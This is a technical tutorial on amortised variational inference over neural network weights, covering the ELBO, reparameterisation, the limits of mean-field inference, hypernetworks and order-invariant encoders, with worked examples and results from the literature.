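# Amortised variational posteriors over neural network weights: building them, regularising them and checking their uncertainty

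## What it means to learn a distribution over network weights

An amortised variational posterior over neural network weights is a probability distribution over the weights of the network that makes predictions, called the predictor. A second network, the encoder, takes a small labelled dataset as input and outputs this distribution. Drawing several sets of weights from the distribution gives several versions of the predictor, and the spread of their answers gives an estimate of how well the dataset determines the answer. Ordinary training produces only one set of weights, so it doesn't provide this estimate.

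The difference matters most when examples are scarce. A predictor with one input, fifty hidden units and one output has 151 weights, counting biases. If it has only five labelled points to learn from, many weight settings will pass close to all five but give different predictions between and beyond them. Training picks one of these settings, depending partly on the random initialisation. A Bayesian approach keeps them all, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data.

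### Likelihood, prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Weighing weight settings against each other requires a predictor that outputs probabilities. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, accordingly treat a network with weights $w$ as a probabilistic model $p(y\mid x,w)$. In classification the softmax output already has this form. In regression the network's output serves as the mean of a Gaussian, and the variance of that Gaussian stands for noise in the labels. For a dataset $D$ of examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the **likelihood** of a weight setting is the probability it gives to the labels that actually occurred:

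$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

The negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss for classification and, up to constants, the squared-error loss for regression with fixed noise. Ordinary training minimises this loss, so it searches for the $w$ with the highest likelihood.

The **prior** $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights that we choose before seeing the data. A common default gives every weight an independent Gaussian with mean 0. Maximising $\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)$ under this prior is equivalent to training with weight decay, but it produces a single $w$ rather than a distribution over weights.

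Bayes' rule combines the two into the **posterior**, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is called the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is the likelihood averaged over the prior on the weights, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to 1.

A user rarely cares about the weights themselves. The quantity of interest is the **posterior predictive**, the distribution over the label $y_*$ of a new input $x_*$ after averaging over the posterior:

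$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y_*\mid x_*,w^{(m)}),\quad w^{(m)}\sim p(w\mid D).$$

In practice, the averaging uses the approximation on the right, which Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) set out in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*. We draw $M$ weight settings, run the predictor with each, and average the probabilities. The result reflects both uncertainty about the weights and noise in the labels.

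### One weight, worked by hand

The smallest possible predictor, $y=wx+\text{noise}$, has one weight. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.25, the prior on $w$ is $\mathcal N(0,1)$ (mean 0, variance 1), and the dataset has two $(x,y)$ points, $(1,\,0.8)$ and $(2,\,2.2)$. Later sections reuse this example, so we work through it in full here.

Up to a constant, the log of likelihood times prior is

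$$-2\left[(0.8-w)^2+(2.2-2w)^2\right]-\tfrac12w^2=-\tfrac12\left(21w^2-41.6w\right)+\text{const}.$$

The factor 2 is $1/(2\times0.25)$. The log posterior is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian. Its precision (one over its variance) is 21, of which the prior contributes 1 and the data contribute $(1^2+2^2)/0.25=20$. Its mean is $20.8/21=0.990$ and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{21}=0.218$. The prior pulls the mean slightly towards zero from the least-squares estimate of 1.04. The two data points reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.218, and the central 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.42.

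For any dataset under this model the recipe is the same:

$$\text{precision}=1+4\sum_i x_i^2,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{4\sum_i x_iy_i}{1+4\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The matrix version of this formula gives the exact posterior for a linear layer with Gaussian noise. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) uses it as the building block of an encoder for whole networks.

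### Why a neural network has no such formula

The hand calculation worked because the prediction was linear in $w$. With a nonlinear hidden layer between input and output, the log-likelihood is no longer quadratic in the weights, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, and the integral for $p(D)$ has no closed form. Blundell and colleagues say exact inference fails because networks have very many weights and their functional form does not lend itself to exact integration.

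The calculation is infeasible by brute force, since a grid of ten values per weight would need $10^{151}$ evaluations for the small predictor above. The shape of the posterior adds to the difficulty. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the predictor's function unchanged, so under the usual prior every peak of the posterior has identical copies elsewhere in weight space. Fifty hidden units can be ordered in about $3\times10^{64}$ ways.

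For any single $w$, computing $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$ takes just one pass of the predictor over the data. Only the normalising constant is intractable, and variational inference avoids computing it.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a distribution $q(w)$ from a manageable family, typically Gaussians, and searches that family for the closest member. Closeness here means the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler),

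$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathbb E_{q}\left[\log q(w)-\log p(w)\right],$$

where $\mathbb E_q$ denotes an average over weights drawn from $q$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

The target is $\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)]$, which contains the unknown posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule for $\log p(w\mid D)$ gives

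$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)]=\mathbb E_q\left[\log q(w)-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w)\right]+\log p(D),$$

and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the bracketed part can never exceed $\log p(D)$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. With the model and prior fixed, $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$. Raising the ELBO by one nat therefore brings $q$ exactly one nat closer to the true posterior, even though nobody can compute the posterior or the distance to it. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) notes that the gap between the ELBO and $\log p(D)$ measures both the looseness of the bound and the error of the approximation.

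Both parts of the ELBO are computable. The expected log-likelihood increases as $q$ puts more probability on weights that fit the data. The KL penalty $\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]$ grows as $q$ moves away from the prior or becomes much narrower than it.

When $q$ and the prior are both Gaussian, the KL penalty needs no sampling. For a single weight,

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\mathcal N(\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)\right]=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12,$$

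and against a standard normal prior this shrinks to $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, the form that Kingma and Welling (2013) derive in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. If the weights are independent under both distributions, the total is the sum over weights. If they are correlated, the general formula for $d$ weights, which *Diffusion Models* (2025) derives step by step, is

$$\tfrac12\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1)+(\mu_2-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1)-d+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_2}{\det\Sigma_1}\right].$$

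In the one-weight example the posterior has $\mu=0.990$ and $\sigma^2=1/21$, so its KL from the prior is $\tfrac12(0.981+0.048-1+3.045)=1.54$ nats. With the two arguments swapped, the KL is 18.78 nats. The ELBO uses the order that averages over $q$, which is practical because $q$ is easy to sample and the exact posterior is not. This order introduces a known bias, because it penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but much less for missing a region that the posterior covers. When the posterior has several peaks, a Gaussian $q$ will often settle on one of them.

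The one-weight example can be solved exactly, so it shows directly how the terms add up. Its log evidence is $-2.633$. The table compares three candidates for $q$.

| Candidate $q$ | Expected log-likelihood | KL from prior | ELBO | KL to exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, mean 0, s.d. 1 | −21.412 | 0 | −21.412 | 18.779 |
| Mean 0.990, s.d. 0.05 | −0.645 | 2.988 | −3.633 | 1.000 |
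| Exact posterior, mean 0.990, s.d. 0.218 | −1.096 | 1.537 | −2.633 | 0 |

In every row, the ELBO and the final column add up to the log evidence. The narrow candidate fits the two data points better than the exact posterior does, but its ELBO is a full nat lower because two noisy points do not justify a standard deviation of 0.05. Maximising the expected log-likelihood alone would favour the narrow candidate and keep shrinking its standard deviation towards zero.

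### Sampling by reparameterisation

For a practical predictor, the expected log-likelihood has no closed form, so it is estimated during training from sampled weights. Gradient descent requires the gradient of this estimate with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which determine the distribution the weights are sampled from, but a random draw cannot be differentiated.

The standard remedy is to move the randomness elsewhere. Draw $\epsilon$ from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, which has no adjustable parameters, and set

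$$w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon.$$

Drawing $\epsilon$ from $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and setting $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ gives the weight the distribution $\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ and makes it a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, with derivatives 1 and $\epsilon$. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $w$ as it would in an ordinary network. This is also the gradient for $\mu$, and multiplying it by $\epsilon$ gives the gradient for $\sigma$. Blundell and colleagues store an unconstrained number $\rho$ and set $\sigma=\log(1+e^\rho)$, which keeps the standard deviation positive.

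In the one-weight example, the log-likelihood has slope $20.8-20w$. When $q$ is the exact posterior, a draw of $\epsilon=0.5$ gives $w=1.10$, and the log-likelihood gradient is $-1.19$ for $\mu$ and $-0.60$ for $\sigma$. Averaged over many draws, the gradient for $\mu$ is $+0.99$. The KL penalty also has a gradient of $0.99$ for $\mu$, but it is subtracted in the ELBO, so the two cancel, as they should at the optimum. Training relies on the average gradient being right, because the gradient from a single draw can have the wrong sign, as it does here for $\mu$.

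An older estimator avoids differentiating through the sample by multiplying the log-likelihood of each draw by the gradient of $\log q$. Kingma and Welling reject it as too noisy to be practical, and the toy case supports this. The older estimator's gradient estimates for $\mu$ have a standard deviation of 10.9 around the true value of 0.99, compared with 4.4 for reparameterisation.

### Amortised inference

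The standard variational approach optimises $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for one dataset and starts again when another arrives. Amortised inference instead trains a network, the encoder, to handle any dataset of a given kind. The encoder, with parameters $\phi$, takes a dataset $D$ and outputs the means and standard deviations (or some richer description) of a distribution $q_\phi(w\mid D)$ over the predictor's weights. The method is called "amortised" because training the encoder takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over all later datasets, each of which needs only a single pass through the encoder.

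The one-weight recipe is already an encoder of this sort, and it returns the exact posterior. Given both points, it returns mean 0.990 and standard deviation 0.218. Given only $(1,\,0.8)$, it returns mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.447, and given no data it returns the prior. It handles datasets of any size, and the order of the examples doesn't matter because the recipe depends on the data only through sums. Mittal and colleagues note that a learned encoder's output should not depend on order either, because the true posterior doesn't. For a nonlinear predictor, nobody can write down the exact recipe, so an encoder has to be trained to approximate it.

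To learn such a mapping the encoder needs many datasets, each belonging to its own task. A task is one prediction problem from a family of related problems. In the Omniglot benchmark, for instance, a task may be to tell five unfamiliar handwritten characters apart after one example of each. Ashman, Rochussen and Weller (2023), in *Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning*, train their encoder on the ELBO averaged over $J$ such datasets:

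$$\max_\phi\;\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb E_{q_\phi(w\mid D_j)}\left[\log p(D_j\mid w)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left[q_\phi(w\mid D_j)\,\|\,p(w)\right]\Big).$$

We now optimise the shared $\phi$, which produces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every dataset, instead of tuning $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each dataset as in the single-dataset ELBO.

This objective scores the weights on the same examples that the encoder has read. Many systems instead divide each task in two, as *Neural Processes* (2018) does. The **context set** holds the labelled examples that the encoder reads. The **target set** holds further examples of the same task on which training scores the predictions. The split imitates the eventual use, in which the encoder receives a few labelled examples and the predictor has to answer for inputs outside them. One step of this training, usually called meta-training, goes as follows:

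1. Draw a task and divide its examples into a context set $D$ and a target set.
2. Pass $D$ through the encoder to obtain $q_\phi(w\mid D)$.
3. Draw one or more weight settings by reparameterisation.
4. Run the predictor with those weights and compute the objective, including the log-probability of the target labels.
5. Backpropagate through the sampled weights into the encoder and update $\phi$.

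The target labels enter only at the fourth step. If the encoder also received them, it could encode the answers in the weights. The exact objective varies. Rochussen and Fortuin, for example, add the ELBO of the context set to the log-probability of the target set. At test time, a new task supplies a context set and unlabelled inputs, and $\phi$ stays fixed. The system must therefore generalise both to new examples within a task and to tasks that were absent from meta-training.

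Gordon, Bronskill and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference for Prediction*, tested whether this kind of training can recover a known posterior. They generated 250 tasks, each with its own hidden mean, and gave the encoder five noisy observations per task in one experiment and ten in another, with 15 more as the target set. The encoder had four trainable parameters: a slope and an intercept for the posterior mean, and the same for the log of the variance, both applied to the sum of the observations. On unseen tasks its output closely matched the exact Gaussian posterior, although the training objective had scored only predictions, not how close $q$ was to the posterior. The test was easy because, with a fixed number of observations, the exact mean is a linear function of their sum and the exact variance is constant, so the encoder could represent the exact posterior.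 The result is good evidence that training finds the posterior when the encoder can express it, but it doesn't tell us how well training works for a predictor with thousands of interacting weights, whose posterior a Gaussian $q$ usually cannot express.

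## How an amortised posterior differs from a standard Bayesian neural network

A standard Bayesian neural network has no encoder, so its variational posterior is fitted to a single dataset, and each new dataset requires running the whole optimisation again. Whether an encoder is worth building depends mostly on how many similar datasets will arrive and how much accuracy is lost by computing the posterior in a single pass.

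### Bayes by Backprop, step by step

The usual method for one dataset is **mean-field variational inference**, in which $q$ is a Gaussian that treats every weight as independent of the others. Blundell and colleagues named their version Bayes by Backprop. It runs as follows:

1. Give every weight its own trainable mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The small predictor with 151 weights then has 302 numbers to train.
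2. Draw one set of weights by reparameterisation.
3. Run the predictor on a minibatch and compute the log-likelihood. If the dataset splits into $M$ minibatches, subtract $1/M$ of the KL penalty each time, so that a full pass over the data charges the penalty once.
4. Backpropagate through the sampled weights and update every $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the ELBO stops rising.

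### What the independence assumption costs

Adding a second weight to the earlier one-weight example shows the problem. Let the predictor be $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\text{noise}$, with the same noise variance of 0.25 and a standard normal prior on each weight. Suppose the two inputs are always equal in training, with points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and labels 0.8 and 2.2. These data determine the sum $w_1+w_2$ quite well but provide no information about the difference. A larger value of one weight must therefore be offset by a smaller value of the other, which gives the two weights a correlation of about $-0.95$ in the exact posterior.

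A mean-field $q$ cannot represent that correlation. The best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of $1/21 \approx 0.048$, while the true variance is 0.51. The effect on predictions depends on the test input. The standard deviations below leave out label noise.

| Test input | Exact posterior | Best mean-field posterior |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, in line with the training data | 0.22 | 0.31 |
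| $(1,-1)$, unlike the training data | 1.41 | 0.31 |

The mean-field posterior gives both inputs the same uncertainty, which is somewhat too high for the familiar input and far too low for the unfamiliar one. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that this pattern is general for linear regression with known noise and equal prior variance on all weights. The mean-field predictive variance is never below the exact one when averaged over the training inputs, and never above it when averaged over test inputs spread evenly in all directions. So mean-field inference is overconfident about the weights, as textbooks say, but can be underconfident in its predictions near the training data. Rescaling doesn't solve this, because roughly halving the variances in the example would correct the first row of the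 table but make the second row worse.

Nonlinear predictors add a different failure. When the training inputs form two separate clusters, a good posterior should be less certain in the gap between them, because many functions fit both clusters but disagree in the middle. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a mean-field Gaussian over a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units often cannot represent this extra uncertainty. On certain line segments through input space, such as those that cross the origin between the clusters, the output variance at a point in the gap cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends, so a predictor that is confident at both clusters must also be confident between them.

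The reason is fairly simple. With the hidden-layer weights held fixed, and independent output weights $w_i$, the variance of the output is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}(b),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Every term is convex in $x$, so the sum cannot bulge upwards in the middle. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so allow a bulge. Randomness in the hidden-layer weights loosens the restriction but doesn't remove it. Foong and colleagues checked that the model itself was not to blame by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as a reference for the exact posterior. It gave markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, while mean-field inference was as confident in the gap as at the data.

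Depth helps, but not reliably. With two hidden layers and enough units, some mean-field distribution can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired, but maximising the ELBO may not find it, and Foong and colleagues still saw similar failures in deeper networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), however, found that a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units showed substantial uncertainty in the gap between training regions, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Evaluations should test this gap directly, because *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that mean-field inference did well on the standard UCI regression benchmark but could fail catastrophically on a version whose test points lay in the gap.

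The mean-field optimum also tends to put most of its probability on one peak when the posterior has several well-separated peaks. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) gave the first theoretical explanation of this and showed that its severity depends on where the peaks lie relative to each other. In the paper's experiments, adding a trainable rotation of the weight space improved coverage.

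Modelling correlations between weights need not take many parameters. For an $m\times n$ weight matrix, mean-field inference stores $2mn$ numbers. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead writes the matrix as a product of two thin random matrices of rank $r$, which together have only $r(m+n)$ entries. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer and rank 10, it needs distributions over 20,000 entries instead of a million. Weights that share a factor become correlated automatically. However, $q$ covers only matrices of rank $r$ or lower.

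### Where an encoder differs

| | Mean-field inference | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| What training optimises | A mean and a standard deviation for every weight | The encoder's parameters, which all datasets share |
| Cost of a new dataset | A full optimisation | One pass of the encoder |
| Data needed beforehand | None | Many related datasets, or a simulator that generates them |
| Source of the prior | Chosen by hand | Chosen by hand or learned across tasks |
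| Correlations between weights | None | Whatever the encoder's output distribution allows |
| Unfamiliar dataset | The optimiser fits it like any other | The output can be wrong without any warning |

An encoder that outputs one mean and one standard deviation per weight still produces a mean-field posterior, with no correlations between weights. The theorem of Foong and colleagues applies to every distribution in the mean-field family, however it was chosen, so this posterior has the same difficulty representing uncertainty between clusters of data. Amortising makes inference faster, but a more expressive posterior requires a richer output distribution.

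Rochussen and Fortuin trained their mean-field baseline for 20,000 optimisation steps on one small dataset. They also trained their encoder for 20,000 steps, but each step used five datasets, so training took 100,000 passes over a dataset, as many as five mean-field runs. By that count, training the encoder takes less computation than separate mean-field runs once there are six or more datasets. The real threshold is higher because each encoder pass takes more computation. Their encoder works through the predictor layer by layer and has to invert matrices, and doubling the width of every layer multiplies its running time by about 16. The factor is about four for an ordinary pass through the predictor, so the design suits small predictors.

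Data may be the harder constraint. The encoder in that experiment trained on 50,000 datasets, which were easy to produce because a program generated them. A hospital with records from twelve wards has only twelve datasets, and more computing power would not give it more.

Training on many datasets makes it possible to learn a prior that captures what the solutions to different tasks have in common. Blundell and colleagues tried to learn the prior's parameters along with the posterior from a single dataset and got worse results. A prior has few parameters, so it adapts quickly to the poor weights of early training, and the KL term then penalises moving the posterior away from them.

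The last row of the table matters most in deployment. Mean-field inference optimises the ELBO for each new dataset, whether or not it resembles earlier ones. An encoder applies a fixed mapping, and a single pass does not check whether the resulting posterior fits the new data. The risk of a poor fit is often acceptable for a stream of small, similar datasets that need quick answers, but there is little reason to amortise for one important dataset when no similar datasets exist.

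### Hypernetworks that do not read a dataset

"Hypernetwork" has two different meanings in the literature, and the names of the methods don't distinguish them. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* (Krueger, Huang and colleagues, 2017) trains a network $h$ that turns random noise $\epsilon$ into weights $w=h(\epsilon)$ for the predictor. Each new draw of noise gives another sample from $q(w)$. The training data influence $h$ only through the ELBO during training and are never an input to $h$. A new dataset therefore requires a new $h$, just as it requires new means and variances in Bayes by Backprop, which is the special case where $h$ only scales and shifts each noise value separately.

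An amortised posterior is more flexible than a standard one. Krueger and colleagues fitted the predictor $\hat y=abx$ to data from $y=x+\text{noise}$, where $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ are equally good. Their $q$ gave substantial probability to both solutions. A single Gaussian could do this only by also covering the bad values between them. The KL penalty requires the density $q(w)$, so they made $h$ invertible and computed the density with the change-of-variables formula. For large predictors, they generated only one scale factor per unit and learned the remaining parameters as fixed numbers, so the posterior covers only the scale factors rather than all the weights.

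*Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pawlowski, Brock and colleagues, 2017) introduces Bayes by Hypernet, which also turns noise into weights for one fixed dataset. It drops the requirement that the network be invertible, so $q(w)$ has no computable density. The method instead estimates the KL penalty one weight at a time, from distances between nearby samples. This omits the part of the KL that comes from correlations between weights, so the objective penalises too little the correlated posteriors that the method was meant to allow. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Bayes by Hypernet had an error of 0.56 per cent, against 0.72 per cent for Bayes by Backprop, but took 11,504 seconds to run, against 2,892.

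These methods differ from an amortised posterior in what the weight-generating network receives as input at test time. A network that receives only noise represents one posterior, while a network whose input includes a context set can produce a different posterior for every task.

Researchers are still developing single-dataset inference, including for language models. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune these models, freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes $A$ and $B$ random. For each, it passes a still smaller random matrix through a learned invertible transformation, as in a Bayesian hypernetwork, then uses a further Gaussian step to expand the result to the size of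 $A$ or $B$. Training maximises an ELBO on the fine-tuning data. If all the randomness shrinks to zero, the method reduces to a deterministic LoRA update.

Bayesian-LoRA adds about 0.42 million parameters and takes roughly 1.2 times as long to train as LoRA. Lin and colleagues tested it on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters and report that, in the best case, it reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 84 per cent. The method isn't amortised, so it has to be trained again for each new fine-tuning dataset. For an organisation with one valuable dataset, training for a fifth longer is far easier than assembling thousands of fine-tuning datasets for an encoder.

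### A direct test against the true posterior

Predictive scores do not measure how close $q$ is to the true posterior, since a poor posterior may still predict well. Rochussen and Fortuin measured the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, using the identity from the previous section that it equals $\log p(D)$ minus the ELBO. This requires $\log p(D)$, which is normally intractable.

They made $p(D)$ feasible to estimate by generating the data from the model. The predictor had one input, two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and one output. They drew its weights from the prior, evaluated it at between 21 and 42 random inputs, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the prior had produced the dataset, new weights drawn from it had a reasonable chance of fitting the data. They could therefore estimate $p(D)$ by averaging the likelihood over 10 million such draws. They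 estimated each method's ELBO from 10,000 posterior samples. An error in $\log p(D)$ would shift every method's KL by the same amount, so the ordering of the methods is more trustworthy than the KL values themselves.

The meta-trained encoder had learned from 50,000 datasets produced in the same way, with the prior held fixed. Its competitors each trained on the test dataset alone:

- an encoder of the same design, trained only on that dataset;
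- mean-field inference;
- an inducing-point method, which builds each layer's posterior from ten learned pseudo-examples;
- Gaussian posteriors with correlations among the weights feeding each unit, within each layer, or across the whole network.

The paper repeats the comparison for 40 assumed noise levels between 0.01 and 10, with four runs each. It concludes that its encoder approximates the true posterior well, and it calls the fully correlated Gaussian "very poor". Every method did worse as the assumed noise fell, as expected, because precise labels leave a narrower and more awkwardly shaped posterior. Mean-field inference and the correlated Gaussians deteriorated most, so their ELBOs were highest at noise levels above the true 0.1. Choosing the noise level by maximising the ELBO with these methods will therefore tend to overestimate it.

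The failure of the full-covariance Gaussian is surprising because that family contains every mean-field Gaussian, so its best member cannot be worse than the best mean-field posterior. The failure also means that capturing correlations between layers cannot explain the encoder's success, since the full-covariance Gaussian captures them too.

Rochussen and Fortuin tentatively suggest that the explanation is the symmetries of the weight space. Swapping hidden units produces many equivalent peaks, and a single Gaussian over all the weights has to approximate all of them at once. Their encoder samples the first layer's weights, computes the next layer's posterior given that sample, and repeats this for each later layer. It also supplies target outputs for every hidden unit, which fixes each unit's role. As a result, each layer's posterior has only one peak.

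The experiment didn't isolate this explanation, and the training details suggest a simpler one, that the full-covariance Gaussian was hard to train. Leaving biases aside, the predictor has 440 weights, so a full covariance matrix has 97,020 distinct entries to learn from a few dozen points. The experiment started this method at a tenth of the learning rate used for mean-field inference, and the paper describes the inducing-point method as much more stable to train. If the full-covariance Gaussian fell short of mean-field inference at any noise level, the optimiser must have failed, for whatever reason, to find a good member of the family. A richer posterior is useful in practice only if training can find a good fit.

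The result supports this encoder when the predictor is small and the datasets come from the same source as the encoder's training data. It is weaker evidence for amortisation in general, because the encoder differs from most of the methods it was compared with in the form of its posterior as well as in being amortised.

### The amortisation gap and iterative refinement

An encoder's output can miss the true posterior for two reasons. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, set out the standard distinction for variational autoencoders, where the encoder reads one data point. With a whole dataset $D$ in its place, and $q^*$ as the best member of the chosen family for that dataset, it becomes

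$$\mathrm{KL}[q_\phi(w|D)\,\|\,p(w|D)]=\underbrace{\log p(D)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q_\phi)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

The **approximation gap** comes from the limits of the variational family. For example, no mean-field Gaussian can match a correlated posterior. The **amortisation gap** is the further loss from using the encoder's output instead of optimising $q$ for each dataset. It can arise because the encoder is too small, was trained too briefly, or is given a dataset unlike those it was trained on.

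In the two-weight example, the best mean-field posterior is 1.19 nats from the exact one, which is the approximation gap. If an encoder gets both means right but outputs standard deviations of 0.3 instead of the optimal 0.218, it adds an amortisation gap of 0.25 nats.

**Iterative refinement** starts from the encoder's output and improves it for the dataset at hand. The simplest version takes a few gradient steps on the ELBO. In the example, one step of size 0.25 on $\log\sigma$ reduces the standard deviations from 0.3 to 0.240 and the amortisation gap from 0.25 to 0.02 nats. A second step reduces the gap to 0.004 nats. The approximation gap stays at 1.19 nats however many steps are taken, because every step remains within the mean-field family.

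The increase in the ELBO during refinement is a lower bound on the amortisation gap, and measuring it doesn't require $\log p(D)$. A large increase on a new dataset suggests that the encoder's initial approximate posterior was poor.

The amount of computation refinement adds depends on when it happens. At test time, a few steps take little computation compared with a full optimisation. Some methods also refine during training, so that the encoder learns to provide good starting points. Pollastro and colleagues point out that backpropagating through the refinement steps makes memory and computation grow with the number of steps. Their alternative keeps a single pass and uses a hypernetwork to adjust the encoder's parameters for each input. It improved the ELBO on held-out images, but they tested it on autoencoders, not on distributions over network weights.

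*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient step with a learned one. A transformer receives the current weights and a minibatch of the new task's data, and outputs improved weights. It can use the observations, the gradients of the loss, or both. It is trained only to improve the weights in a single step, which avoids backpropagating through the whole sequence of steps. The table gives the errors on new tasks after 1, 5 and 10 steps. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

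| Training tasks → test tasks | Observations only | Gradients only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (squared error) | 16.3, 0.5, 0.3 | 51.3, 4.1, 0.5 | 25.1, 0.6, 0.4 |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST (% wrong) | 40.5, 34.3, 35.3 | 66.7, 51.8, 43.5 | 48.2, 37.5, 32.0 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 (% wrong) | 60.9, 46.9, 28.8 | 44.9, 17.9, 14.7 | 70.2, 42.1, 24.8 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet (% wrong) | 90.8, 95.2, 93.2 | 88.5, 83.1, 83.4 | 96.7, 93.8, 92.5 |

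One step with observations only is an ordinary one-pass encoder. Further steps often improved on it greatly, including on unfamiliar data such as CIFAR-10, where the error fell by more than half. But on the ImageNet tasks, which have up to 100 classes, extra steps with observations alone made results slightly worse, and even the best variant got more than 80% of answers wrong. Gradients helped most on these tasks, probably because they show directly how the current weights are failing when there are many weights to set and few examples per class.

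In these experiments, Mittal and colleagues inferred a single set of weights for a linear predictor rather than a distribution over weights. Their results show that repeated passes can correct a bad first guess about the weights, but not whether learned updates can do the same for the uncertainty. Gradient steps on the ELBO address the uncertainty more directly because they adjust the standard deviations as well as the means.

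## Building an encoder from a training set to a weight distribution

The encoder has to produce a usable weight distribution in its first pass, whether or not refinement follows. Its output must not depend on the order of the examples in the context set, and it must output a manageable number of values even when the predictor has many weights. Two designs meet these requirements. VERSA, by Gordon and colleagues, outputs a distribution over only the last layer's weights, one class at a time. Rochussen and Fortuin's amortised linear layer computes a posterior for every layer by linear regression.

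### Order and the number of examples

An ordinary network could read the context set as one long vector, but it would accept only a fixed number of examples, and shuffling them would change its output. The usual remedy is to pass each labelled example through the same network $e$, add up the results, and pass the total through a second network $r$:

$$\text{output}=r\Big(\sum_n e(x_n,y_n)\Big).$$

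The order of the examples doesn't affect the total, and its length is the same for any number of examples. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves that if the examples come from a countable collection, every order-invariant function of a set can be written in this form. The proof assigns each possible example a number $c$ and sets $e$ to $4^{-c}$, so that each set has its own total and $r$ can map that total to any output. For real-valued examples and a fixed set size, *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) shows that this form can approximate any continuous order-invariant function as closely as desired. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find suitable networks, and no real network could store a whole dataset in the digits of one number.

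The recipe for the one-weight example already has this form. There $e(x,y)=(x^2,\,xy)$, and $r$ turns the two totals into a precision and a mean.

Many encoders average instead of adding, which keeps the input to $r$ on the same scale for any number of examples but discards that number. Suppose the one-weight dataset contained each of its two points twice. The averages of $x^2$ and $xy$ would stay at 2.5 and 2.6, so an encoder that received only the averages would return the same posterior as before, although the standard deviation of the exact posterior would fall from 0.218 to 0.156. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) prefers sums in theoretical work because they preserve the size of the set. An encoder that averages can recover this information if it also receives the number of examples as an input.

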